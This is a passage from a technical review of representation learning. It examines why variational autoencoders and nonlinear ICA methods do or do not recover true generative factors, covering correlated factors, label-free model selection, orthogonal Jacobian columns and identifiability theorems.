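where N is a diagonal matrix of average noise variances. The noise makes each latent's variance larger but leaves the covariances between latents unchanged, so the correlations shrink. Suppose the means of two latents have variance 0.01 and correlation 0.9, and the noise has variance 0.99. The sampled latents then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.009. Latents that carry little information look like this, and strong regularisation tends to produce more of them, which may explain part of the pattern.

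A method can remove almost all correlation from the codes that its loss penalises while the codes that people later use remain strongly correlated. Many of these models don't achieve independence in the representation used to compute the metrics, and independence would not be enough to identify the true factors anyway.

### Training on correlated factors

The benchmarks in the 2019 study had independent factors, which are unusual outside the laboratory. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height, which rise together in any sample of people, though we can imagine either one changing alone. Its experiments used 4,260 models trained on data in which one pair of factors was correlated.

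They also proved that correlation between the true factors makes the problem worse for a model with a fixed prior of independent latents. In the impossibility theorem, entangled and disentangled models fit equally well. But if the true factors are dependent, and a smooth invertible map can turn them into variables with the prior's distribution, only an entangled model can match the data perfectly. For example, height and foot length are correlated in people. A disentangled model gives each its own latent, and because those latents are independent, it generates tall people with tiny feet far too often.

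For two Gaussian factors with correlation ρ, we can calculate the cost. The best disentangled model has an average log-likelihood per image that is lower than the optimum by

−½ · log(1 − ρ²)

which is about 0.83 for ρ = 0.9. If the factors have equal variances, their sum and their difference are independent, so a model with one latent for each can reach the optimum. Maximum likelihood therefore favours latents for overall size and for relative foot length over latents for height and foot length.

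The trained models behaved much like this. Träuble and colleagues trained the same six methods as the 2019 study on data with correlated factors, such as object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D. When the correlation was strong, one latent typically changed both factors along their common trend and another changed them across it. On a pairwise entanglement score, where higher values mean that two factors are harder to separate, the correlated pair scored 0.38 and the other pairs had a median of 0.09. Without the correlation, both values were 0.08. The effect was much smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and on MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images (0.20 against 0.16). Weakly correlated factors often remained separable.

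Standard metrics computed over all factors didn't reveal this entanglement, so a model can score well overall even if it badly mixes one pair of factors. Despite the entanglement, one closely examined model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. Correcting the two mixed latents after training, with as few as 100 labelled examples, lowered the entanglement score for the correlated pair in Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17.

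### Did higher scores help later learning?

Locatello and colleagues tested the common argument that disentanglement should let later systems learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's codes, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. On the dSprites datasets, and to some degree on Shapes3D, classifiers were more accurate when the model had a higher disentanglement score. This relation was weaker or absent on the other datasets. It is also hard to interpret, because some disentanglement metrics may partly measure how much information a code contains instead of how well it separates the factors.

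Locatello and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution about this negative result, since few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test other possible benefits such as interpretability.

*Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) reports a more recent negative result on images of skin lesions. Stronger disentanglement greatly changed the geometry of the codes, but it did not improve methods that use distances between codes to judge when a prediction is unreliable. A different kind of readout could still recover the necessary information from the codes.

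### Choosing a model without labels

In real applications, practitioners can't use disentanglement metrics to pick the best of many training runs, because computing the metrics requires knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for other ways to choose a model, but no regularisation strength worked well across datasets. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the overall VAE loss, showed some correlations with the disentanglement scores but no clear pattern.

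They also chose settings on a dataset with labels and transferred them to another. They counted how often a model with these settings was at least as good as one picked at random. Guessing would give about 50%.

| What changed after the settings were chosen | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 80.7% |
| Seed and metric | 62.6% |
| Seed and dataset | 59.3% |
| Seed, metric and dataset | 54.9% |

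Transferring settings to a new dataset works only slightly better than chance. Even when the settings are good, a researcher can't tell from them which of 50 seeds to keep.

Some researchers still choose among training runs by reconstruction error. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports markedly different encodings across ten seeds, but presents results only for the seed with the lowest reconstruction error in each family of models. The paper acknowledges that showing only the best case is a limitation. The results look better than those of a typical run, and the run with the lowest error doesn't necessarily have the best code.

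### When lower loss goes with a worse code

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which ranking codes by reconstruction error puts them in the wrong order. Each observation is high-dimensional random noise plus two hidden signals. A factor λ moves the observation along a fixed direction u, and a factor ν moves it along another fixed direction v. In the paper's main example, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is √2 if λ is more than about 0.67 from zero and −√2 otherwise. So λ completely determines ν, but the two are uncorrelated because λ is equally likely to be positive or negative at any given distance from zero.

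The model also rescales the data along v so that their variance in that direction is no larger than the noise variance. The covariance matrix then contains information about u but not v, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, can recover only u.

Their autoencoder has a single latent. With a as the vector of learned weights and σ as a fixed function, it reconstructs x as

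x̂ = a · σ(aᵀx)

If σ leaves its input unchanged, the autoencoder is linear, and training it on squared error amounts to PCA. The autoencoder then learns a direction related to u but not v. With a suitable nonlinear σ, such as ReLU, and enough data, the learned weights overlap with both u and v.

The linear autoencoder nevertheless has the lower loss. Whatever σ is, the reconstruction lies on the line through the origin in direction a. The closest point to x on that line is its perpendicular projection, which is what a linear autoencoder with weights of length 1 returns, so no nonlinear function can do better for a given direction. In the experiments, the trained linear autoencoder had lower error than the nonlinear ones on both training and test data. But when Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned weights to predict on which side of zero an observation lies along v, the linear autoencoder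 did no better than chance, while the nonlinear ones that had found v made far fewer errors. Among nonlinear functions, too, lower loss did not always mean better prediction. ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU, a similar function, but predicted better with enough data.

This is a stronger failure than the tie in the impossibility theorem, because here the code that misses a factor has the lower loss. The example is deliberately simple, though, and the nonlinear autoencoder does not disentangle the factors either, because its one latent responds to both u and v. Larger nonlinear autoencoders can represent data in ways that linear ones cannot, so the linear one need not always have the lower loss. A code with low reconstruction error preserves much of the input but may still miss the hidden factors.

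### Agreement between seeds as a guide

Duan and colleagues proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which compares runs with one another. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) states the method's two assumptions: disentangled codes from different seeds are alike except for the order and sign of the latents, and entangled codes differ from run to run.

To compare two models, UDR measures how similar each latent in one is to each latent in the other. It ignores latents that carry almost no information. Each remaining latent receives the score

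(largest similarity)² / (sum of its similarities)

A latent with similarities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to the other model's latents scores 0.81, while one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.16. The score for a pair of models is the average over the latents in both, and a model's final score is the median of its scores against models trained from other seeds.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, many of them from the 2019 study. On the two datasets with full labels, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings of four metrics that use labels. This rose to 0.60 when they compared models across all hyperparameter settings. The four metrics correlated with each other at 0.67 on average, so UDR did almost as well without labels. Its scores also correlated at 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned from the codes.

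This is better than anything Locatello and colleagues found, but UDR can't detect a single good run among many bad ones, and it often favours models that leave out factors. More importantly, agreement between runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability, so UDR can give high scores to runs that all learned the same unintended factors. Duan and colleagues accept this, because they count any of several valid sets of factors as a success. Correlated factors are a harder case, because UDR could rate an entangled code highly if many runs learn the same latents for overall size and relative foot length.

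Researchers have since used UDR beyond image models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses it to choose hyperparameters for autoencoders trained on a language model's activations, on the grounds that there appears to be no way to tell good seeds from bad ones without labels. Duan and colleagues had justified their first assumption by the tendency of VAE training to favour particular axes, and had warned that the assumption might not hold for other kinds of model.

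## Why do variational autoencoders sometimes find the right factors?

Duan and colleagues' assumption that VAE training favours particular axes is surprising, because the usual Gaussian prior is rotationally symmetric. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that rotating the latents, with the decoder undoing the rotation, changes neither the likelihood of the data nor the VAE loss, as long as the encoder can output the rotated distributions. Yet on benchmark datasets, β-VAEs often come much closer to one factor per latent than expected by chance.

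Rolínek and colleagues attribute the effect to a restriction in the standard encoder, which always adds independent noise to each latent. Researchers probably adopted this restriction to make the computation easier, which is why the paper's title includes "by accident". A rotated code would usually need correlated noise, which this encoder can't produce, so rotated codes no longer score equally well on the training objective.

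### How independent noise singles out some axes

Close to a given code μ, a smooth decoder f is almost linear. If ε is a small amount of noise, then

f(μ + ε) ≈ f(μ) + Jε

where J is the decoder's Jacobian at μ. Its column cⱼ lists how much each pixel changes when latent j increases slightly, and the length ‖cⱼ‖ measures how strongly that latent affects the image.

Let the decoder's output noise be Gaussian with variance 1 in every pixel. The reconstruction term is then half the squared error plus a constant. The noise εⱼ has mean 0 and variance σⱼ², and it is independent across latents, so the products of different noise terms average to zero. On average, the encoder's noise therefore adds

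½ · Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖²

to the reconstruction term. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term is

½ · Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1 )

Apart from ½μⱼ², latent j therefore contributes

½ · [ σⱼ² (1 + ‖cⱼ‖²) − log σⱼ² − 1 ]

Setting the derivative with respect to σⱼ² to zero gives the best noise level:

σⱼ² = 1 / (1 + ‖cⱼ‖²)

A latent with a strong effect on the image receives little noise, and one with no effect has variance 1, exactly as in the prior. At the best noise level, the first term in the bracket equals 1 and cancels the −1. Up to a constant, the loss for one image is then

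½ ‖x − f(μ)‖² + ½ ‖μ‖² + ½ · Σⱼ log(1 + ‖cⱼ‖²)

If we rotate the latents and the decoder undoes the rotation, the first two terms stay the same, but the third can change because the rotation replaces the columns of J with combinations of them.

Hadamard's inequality shows which rotation makes the third term smallest. For a positive definite matrix, the product of the diagonal entries is at least as large as the determinant, and the two are equal only if all other entries are zero. The matrix I + JᵀJ has the diagonal entries 1 + ‖cⱼ‖², and its other entries are the dot products of different columns. So

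(1 + ‖c₁‖²) · … · (1 + ‖c_d‖²) ≥ det(I + JᵀJ)

Rotating the latents doesn't change det(I + JᵀJ), where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The loss is therefore lowest when the columns of J are orthogonal, meaning that different latents move the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. If the encoder could correlate its noise across latents, it would reach ½ log det(I + JᵀJ) at every rotation, and the loss would not favor any particular axes.

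### An example with two latents

For a two-pixel image and a decoder with columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), the squared column lengths are 4 and 1, so the best noise variances are 0.2 and 0.5. The product in Hadamard's inequality is 5 × 2 = 10, which equals the determinant because the columns are orthogonal.

After a 45-degree rotation of the latents, the columns are about (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). Both have squared length 2.5, so both latents receive noise of variance 0.29, and the product is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. The loss rises by

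½ · log(12.25 / 10) ≈ 0.10

nats per image, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. In the original code, the encoder could put most of its noise in the latent where noise did the least damage. In the rotated code, both latents affect the strong direction, so both have to be fairly precise.

This advantage disappears if the columns have equal length. With columns (2, 0) and (0, 2), every rotation still gives orthogonal columns of length 2, so the product is 25 at every angle and the axes are as arbitrary as before. If the lengths are nearly equal, the advantage is small. With (2, 0) and (0, 1.8), a 45-degree rotation worsens the objective by only about 0.003 nats.

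Rolínek and colleagues observed this when they trained a linear β-VAE with two latents on points drawn uniformly from a rectangle and embedded linearly in three dimensions. When the sides had equal length, restarts produced arbitrarily rotated codes, and the average disentanglement score (a variant of the MIG that also covers continuous factors) was 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 at a ratio of 1.5. Linear ICA could have found the directions of the sides in all three cases, but the β-VAE needed a difference in variance, as PCA does.

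The size of the penalty also depends on the weight β. In a β-VAE, the same derivation gives ½β · log(1 + ‖cⱼ‖²/β) for each latent. For the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation then raises the total by 0.02 at β = 0.1, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.07 at β = 10. This fits what Rolínek and colleagues observed, that orthogonalisation is negligible when β is very small. When β is very large, they found that the VAE instead stops using some of the latents it needs.

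### Does the encoder's noise make the difference?

If the explanation is right, a β-VAE should disentangle less well when its encoder can correlate noise across latent dimensions. Rolínek and colleagues trained such a model on dSprites, and the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder without noise. They also measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal, with 0 meaning exactly orthogonal. The standard β-VAE scored 0.76, the version with correlated noise 1.73 and a random decoder 1.86.

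Their results on synthetic data suggest the same conclusion but vary more. On a nonlinear embedding of a square, the average score was 0.73 (standard deviation 0.16) with independent noise and 0.42 (standard deviation 0.24) with correlated noise. The plain autoencoder scored 0.59.

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) repeated the comparison on dSprites at several values of β, averaging over five runs. Both the MIG and the orthogonality of the columns broadly increased with β when the noise was independent, but neither showed a clear trend when it was correlated.

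Orthogonality also explains some of the variation between seeds. When Rolínek and colleagues trained the same β-VAE repeatedly on dSprites, the runs with more nearly orthogonal columns tended to have higher disentanglement scores. This correlation can't establish which property causes the other. The experiments with correlated noise are better evidence because they change the encoder directly.

### From a linear decoder to a trained network

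The derivation treats the decoder as linear around each code. Real decoders are not exactly linear there, and they have to reconstruct many images at once. Three analyses address these complications in different ways, and each has its own gap.

Rolínek and colleagues keep the local linear approximation but consider the whole training set. They assume that every latent either is almost pure noise, which the decoder ignores, or has very little noise. In their tests, the KL term behaved as this assumption implies for more than 90% of training. They then hold the reconstruction from the encoder's means fixed and optimise the noise levels and a separate rotation at every training example. In this simplified problem, every local minimum is global and makes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian orthogonal at every example. A trained decoder has less freedom, because its rotations at neighbouring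 images must fit together into one smooth function.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, do without the linear approximation but assume that the decoder's output noise is close to zero. They also assume as many latents as observed variables and an encoder flexible enough to find the best mean and variance for every input. Under these conditions the VAE's objective, which is minus the loss, approaches

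log p(x) − [ Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J| ]

The bracket is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For the rotated columns in the example, it is log(2.5/2), or about 0.22 nats, so the penalty is larger than with unit output noise. Nielsen and colleagues had argued earlier that the limit is the log-likelihood alone, which would bring back all the ties. Reizinger and colleagues tested the two claims by fixing a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and training only the encoder. As they reduced the output noise, the objective approached the formula with the penalty. Their proof doesn't cover images, which have far more pixels than latents.

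Allen's identity requires neither small noise nor a linear decoder. Write s² for the variance of the output noise and Σ for the covariance matrix of the encoder's noise. The best Gaussian noise for an image x satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[ JᵀJ − (curvature term) ]

where E is an average over the codes that the encoder samples for x, and the curvature term depends on the reconstruction error and the decoder's second derivatives. Independent noise means that Σ is diagonal. It can only be the best possible noise if the right-hand side is diagonal too, which holds if the columns of J are orthogonal and the curvature term is diagonal.

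The right-hand side can be diagonal even if the columns are not orthogonal anywhere, because its off-diagonal entries may cancel between the two terms or between different sampled codes. The condition also barely constrains the columns at codes that the encoder rarely samples. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle unreliably, and that a larger β helps because it spreads the samples over a wider region. Columns of nearly equal length are probably another reason for the unreliability.

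Even orthogonal columns may not correspond to the intended factors. Suppose that moving the ball on the field by a centimetre changes the picture by the same amount in every direction. Moving it outwards and moving it around the centre are perpendicular changes, so polar latents have orthogonal columns, just as Cartesian ones do. Allen's definition of disentanglement excludes the polar code with a second condition, that the length of each column depends only on its own latent. Changing the ball's direction φ by one degree moves it further when its distance r from the centre is larger, so the column for φ gets longer as r increases. In Allen's analysis, independent noise favours this second condition only approximately, and on dSprites the curvature term was less clearly diagonal than JᵀJ.

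### When the true factors have the wrong geometry

The same penalty can count against the true factors. Suppose that two independent standard Gaussian factors generate a two-pixel image, and that z₁ moves it in the direction (1, 0) and z₂ in the direction (1, 1). A VAE that uses the true factors as latents has columns with squared lengths 1 and 2, so the product is 2 × 3 = 6. The determinant is only 5. The latents

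0.53 z₁ + 0.85 z₂ and 0.85 z₁ − 0.53 z₂

have orthogonal columns and reach a product of 5. Their loss is about 0.09 nats per image lower, although each of them mixes the two factors. With enough data and successful training, a linear VAE will therefore return the mixed latents, which are the principal components of the data.

Allen proves that a linear VAE finds these components, up to order and sign, if their variances differ. Allen counts this as recovering the independent components, because the original z₁ and z₂ cannot be identified from a Gaussian distribution. But someone who wanted to know what happens when only z₁ changes would still have the wrong latents.

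So the VAE loss leads to the true factors only if they move the image in roughly perpendicular directions and with different strengths. Some benchmark factors meet the first requirement. In Shapes3D, for example, floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so they move the image in perpendicular directions. Whether a VAE finds the factors depends on how the loss compares images as well as on the scene. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that VAEs succeed because distances between images under the reconstruction loss happen to correlate with differences in the chosen factors. This correlation can fail, as it does for a small ball on a black field. Once two positions are more than a ball's width apart, the squared error between the pictures is the same at any distance, so it no longer indicates how far the ball has moved.

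The paper also claims that special algorithmic choices and the regularisation term are not responsible for disentanglement. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on correlated noise, where the scores fell even though the images and the reconstruction loss stayed the same. It seems more likely that independent noise makes the loss sensitive to the directions in which images vary, while the data and the reconstruction loss determine those directions.

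Reizinger and colleagues tested the dependence on geometry using three factors and a generating function that preserves angles, so the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal. They then added a linear map that skewed the angles without changing volumes, and repeated this with 100 seeds. The further the columns were from orthogonal, the lower the correlation between the latents and the true factors. On images of simple sprites, their best VAE recovered horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996. But they left out shape and rotation as problematic, and they suspect the VAE succeeded because the datasets they chose had suitable geometry.

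### Small changes to the images

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, set out to remove the helpful geometry from standard benchmarks while keeping the factors. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train many β-VAEs on the original images and select one with a disentangled code and one with an entangled code.
2. Train another network to compute a faint pattern from the true factors of each image. Adding the pattern should make the image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
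3. Add the patterns to the whole dataset and train new models on it.

Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, and no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Shapes3D: pattern | Shapes3D: noise | dSprites: original | dSprites: pattern | dSprites: noise |
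|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The result is clear on Shapes3D, where the patterns lowered the score of every VAE and random noise did not. The patterns brought the β-VAE close to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder. The dSprites results are weaker evidence because random noise also lowered the scores there, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between dSprites images, which noise can easily hide. Retuning the regularisation strength on the altered images helped somewhat, but mainly once the models had stopped using some of their latents.

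PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is a nonlinear ICA method that uses the order of images in a sequence and has no VAE loss. Its scores barely changed on the altered images, so those images still contained the information needed to recover the factors. SlowVAE also uses sequences, and its model is identifiable in theory, yet its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Much of its success on the original images therefore seems to come from the same geometry that helps the other VAEs.

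This experiment kept the factors and changed the images slightly, whereas the impossibility theorem redefines the factors. The patterns were designed to mislead VAEs, so they don't show how often natural data would mislead them. Simon and colleagues also connect the success of VAEs to synthetic or structured datasets whose factors act in orthogonal directions. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have the structure that VAEs need.

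## Can assumptions about the generating function single out one solution?

VAEs tend toward orthogonal columns only as a side effect of how their encoders add noise. Researchers can also explicitly assume such a property of the generating function f and prove what follows from it. The impossibility theorem builds alternatives f̂ from f using measure-preserving maps that mix the factors. An assumption removes this ambiguity if f satisfies it and every such f̂ violates it. This approach needs no labels, but the assumption has to be true of the data.

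### Factors that act in orthogonal directions

Gresele and colleagues propose independent mechanism analysis, which assumes that the columns of the Jacobian of f are orthogonal. They motivate this condition with the example of a party where microphones record several people talking at once. The factors are the voices, and each speaker's influence on the recording depends on where that person stands. Because nobody has arranged the speakers to suit the microphones or one another, their influences should not be finely tuned to each other. "Independent" here refers to how the factors act on the observation, not to how often their values occur together.

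If there are as many observed variables as factors, the condition is

|det J| = ‖c₁‖ · … · ‖c_n‖

where cⱼ is column j of the Jacobian J. The determinant gives the volume of the box that the columns span, and this volume equals the product of the side lengths only if the sides meet at right angles. The difference between the logarithms of the two sides is the penalty that a VAE incurs when its output noise is close to zero, and one can also add it to the training loss of other models.

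An older criterion from causal inference requires the local change in volume under f, log |det J|, to be uncorrelated with the factors' density. Gresele and colleagues show that this criterion can't rule out the Darmois construction, because it holds automatically when the factors are uniform and the Darmois construction always returns uniform latents.

Orthogonality does exclude the Darmois solution in the example of height and weight, where y₁ is the height percentile and y₂ the weight percentile among people of that height. Raising y₂ changes only weight. Raising y₁ makes the person taller, and also heavier, since the same percentile in a taller group means a higher weight. The dot product of the two columns is therefore

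(∂x₂/∂y₁) · (∂x₂/∂y₂)

where x₂ is weight. The second term is always positive, so the product is zero everywhere only if weight doesn't depend on height at all. This calculation doesn't cover every spurious solution, because one can transform the data before starting the construction.

The rotated-Gaussian solution for the ball also fails. Suppose the field is square and the ball is at (0.9, 0.5). A small rise in the first new coordinate moves the ball in the direction (0.12, −0.28), and a small rise in the second moves it in the direction (0.12, 0.28). The angle between these directions is about 132 degrees. At the centre of the field the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so checking only there would not reveal the problem.

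### How much must the function be restricted?

Ruling out the known counterexamples does not prove that no others exist. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* seeks such a proof for several classes of functions, each of which restricts the Jacobian differently. It assumes throughout that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian.

| Class | Condition on the Jacobian | Result |
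|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | The same at every point | Identifiable |
| Local isometries | Columns orthogonal, all of length 1 | Identifiable |
| Conformal maps | Columns orthogonal, equal in length at each point | Identifiable |
| Orthogonal coordinates | Columns orthogonal, of any length | Locally identifiable |
| Volume-preserving maps | Determinant 1 or −1 | Not identifiable, even locally |

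The paper credits the result for local isometries to earlier work by Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021). If two local isometries f and g generate the same data, the map from the latents of g to those of f must preserve lengths, because both functions do. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve lengths, so the two solutions differ by a linear map and a shift. Comon's theorem for linear ICA then rules out every rotation that mixes the factors.

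Pictures of a round ball on an empty field fit this class. Moving the ball by a millimetre changes the picture by the same amount wherever the ball is, and horizontal and vertical moves change it in perpendicular directions. If the ball's size also varies, f is no longer a local isometry, because moving a large ball changes more pixels than moving a small one. The columns of its Jacobian are still orthogonal, and re-expressing size can make all three equal in length at each point. The function is then conformal, meaning it preserves angles.

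The map between two conformal solutions is also conformal. With three or more factors, Liouville's theorem restricts this map to combinations of shifts, rotations, uniform scalings and inversions, which turn space inside out around a point. Requiring the factors to be independent then determines them up to order, sign, shift and a common scale. With two factors there are many more conformal maps, so the proof also requires each factor to have a bounded range and a density that stays away from zero and infinity. This two-factor result improves on the 1999 result of Hyvärinen and Pajunen, which left a rotation undetermined.

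Simon and colleagues prove that, for three or more factors and a conformal f, knowing the region that the factors occupy is enough to complete the argument without assuming independence. The solution is then unique up to the symmetries of that region, unless an inversion can map the region onto itself, as with a ball.

When the factors are uniform, requiring f to preserve volume rules out none of the wrong solutions from the impossibility theorem, even though the restriction looks strong. A map preserves the uniform distribution exactly when it preserves volume, so if f preserves volume, f̂ does too. The rotated-Gaussian coordinates for the ball are an example of a wrong solution that remains.

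Orthogonal coordinates give an intermediate result, local identifiability. Roughly, this means that one can't reach a wrong solution by gradually deforming the true one within the class, although separate wrong solutions may exist further away. Orthogonality excludes the Darmois solutions, but whether it gives full identifiability on its own was still an open question in August 2026, according to Forré.

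### Does a new theorem overturn the impossibility result?

Simon and colleagues prove full identifiability for functions with orthogonal columns, even if the factors are statistically dependent. They write that their findings challenge the accepted view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But their proof for dependent factors assumes much more than the impossibility theorem does:

- The function f is real-analytic, so its behaviour near any one point determines it everywhere.
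- The columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal at every setting of the factors.
- Any two models in the allowed class satisfy a technical condition on joint variation.
- Each factor has a bounded range, and every combination of values within these ranges is possible.

The last assumption replaces statistical independence. It allows altitude and temperature to be correlated, for example, as long as warm places at high altitude can occur, such as a heated room on a mountain. Simon and colleagues show with a counterexample that orthogonality isn't enough without this assumption. If f is the identity, the observed variables are the factors, the columns are orthogonal, and a suitable distribution over the factors can reproduce any data. Height and weight would then count as their own hidden factors, and so would any rotated combination of the two.

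In the ball example, both Cartesian and polar latents give orthogonal columns, so the choice depends on which combinations of values can occur. On a square field, only the Cartesian pair can take every combination, so the theorem selects it, even if the ball is usually near one diagonal. If the field is a quarter of a ring, every distance can occur with every direction, and the theorem selects the polar pair. On a circular field, no pair of latents meets all the conditions, because the latents would have to fill a rectangle, and a smooth map that stays invertible up to the edge can't turn the rectangle's corners into parts of a smooth circle.

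The condition on joint variation is harder to interpret. At each point, the directions in which one model's latents move the image are a rotated version (possibly with a reflection) of the directions for the other model. Call this rotation R. The condition says that if R doesn't change, to any order, when one latent varies alone, then it doesn't change when several vary together. An angle equal to u₁ · u₂ would violate it at the origin, since the angle stays at zero when either latent varies alone but not when both do. The proof shows why Simon and colleagues need this condition:

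1. Rescale the latents of both models so that each set fills a cube. The map from one cube to the other must take faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
2. Along an edge, this forces R to do nothing except reorder the axes or flip their signs. It can't switch from one reordering to another without a jump, so it stays constant along the edge.
3. At a corner, R therefore doesn't change when any one latent varies alone.
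4. By the condition on joint variation, R doesn't change there when several latents vary together either.
5. Because the functions are real-analytic, R must then be constant everywhere, so each latent matches one factor.

Without the fourth step, the argument would constrain R at the edges of the cube but not in its interior. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect belonging to a group of factors, but to none of them individually, would be a mechanism for which no factor is responsible. They also say that it is ultimately a condition on each model separately, but as stated it compares two models. If the true model and a rival violate it together, at least one of them must be excluded from the class, but the condition doesn't determine which. Even someone who knew the true f exactly couldn't check the condition without knowing which rivals to consider.

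A companion result applies to independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, and allows unbounded ranges. It keeps the conditions on f and also requires that the other factors still have an effect as any one factor approaches the end of its range. On a circular field, polar latents are independent but fail this added condition, because direction has no effect on the picture when the ball is at the centre.

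None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, which concerns a class containing all smooth invertible functions. Simon and colleagues state that the problem has no unique solution without further constraints. Orthogonality with a complete set of combinations is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues called for. The new theorem is also compatible with Forré's more cautious assessment, since it doesn't rely on orthogonality alone.

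Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each observation. The training data were simulated from three, six or nine factors, using functions with orthogonal columns. Flows with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal columns fitted the data equally well. Flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, including when the factors were dependent. The quality of the fit therefore didn't show which flows had recovered the factors. The simulated data met the assumptions by design, so the results don't show how often real images would.

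Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a meaningful factor, not as something to verify in a dataset. This makes the theorem easier to defend but narrows what it guarantees. For example, a person can change a lamp's brightness and a camera's exposure separately, but both lighten almost the whole photograph, so their effects are far from orthogonal. Under this definition they aren't separate factors, and a method that enforces orthogonality would have to return some other pair. One can check in the data whether all combinations of factor values occur, but only after deciding what the factors are.

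### Piecewise-affine decoders and Gaussian mixtures

Another approach restricts both the function and the distribution of the factors. Many neural networks, including those with ReLU units, compute piecewise-affine functions, which divide the space of codes into regions and apply one linear map plus a shift in each region. Kivva and colleagues (2022) combined such decoders with a Gaussian mixture, in which each code comes from one of several Gaussians chosen at random. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) extends this work to decoders that jump at the boundaries between regions or send several codes to the same observation.

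The rotated-Gaussian map bends space smoothly, so combining it with a piecewise-affine decoder usually gives a function outside the class. To exclude piecewise-affine rivals as well, Wu uses the fact that an affine rule turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. Wherever the same rules are active, the density of the data is a finite sum of Gaussian densities. Such a sum has only one decomposition, so any rival model must produce the same list of Gaussians. Three further conditions allow Wu to match the two models piece by piece:

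- No two combinations of a rule and a mixture component produce the same Gaussian.
- Each rule has a boundary in the space of observations at which it alone switches on or off.
- No affine map, other than the one that changes nothing, leaves the mixture of codes unchanged.

An equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1 and 1 violates the last condition, because changing the sign of every code gives the same mixture. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 remove this symmetry.

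How much can be recovered depends on how many of these conditions hold. The first condition, with a suitable boundary for just one rule, determines the distribution of the codes up to an affine map. All three together also determine the decoder up to the same map. Recovering the code behind each observation also requires that no two codes produce the same observation. The affine map may still mix every factor with every other. Wu reduces the ambiguity to order, scale and shift by adding conditions on the mixture components, including that the factors are independent within each component.

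Some of these conditions are easier to examine than orthogonality. The first condition holds for almost all parameter values. Since the distribution of the codes is known up to an affine map, one could look for symmetries in the fitted mixture. But this check is informative only if the true factors follow a Gaussian mixture and f is piecewise affine, which the data can't establish. Wu's theorems also assume the same number of observed variables as factors, which excludes most images.

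The guarantee is also fragile when there are many pieces. Piecewise-affine functions can approximate smooth ones very closely, including the mixing maps in the impossibility theorem, so a wrong model with enough pieces can produce almost the same data as the true one. The guarantee is about exact distributions, so it doesn't establish how much data an analyst would need to tell the two models apart.

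### When observations depend on different factors

The remaining assumptions concern which factors affect which observed variables. A factor has no effect on a variable if the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is zero at every setting of the factors. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier conditions of this kind. Moran and colleagues (2021) require every factor to have at least two observed variables that depend on it alone. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) require every factor to have a group of observed variables for which it is the only factor that affects them all.

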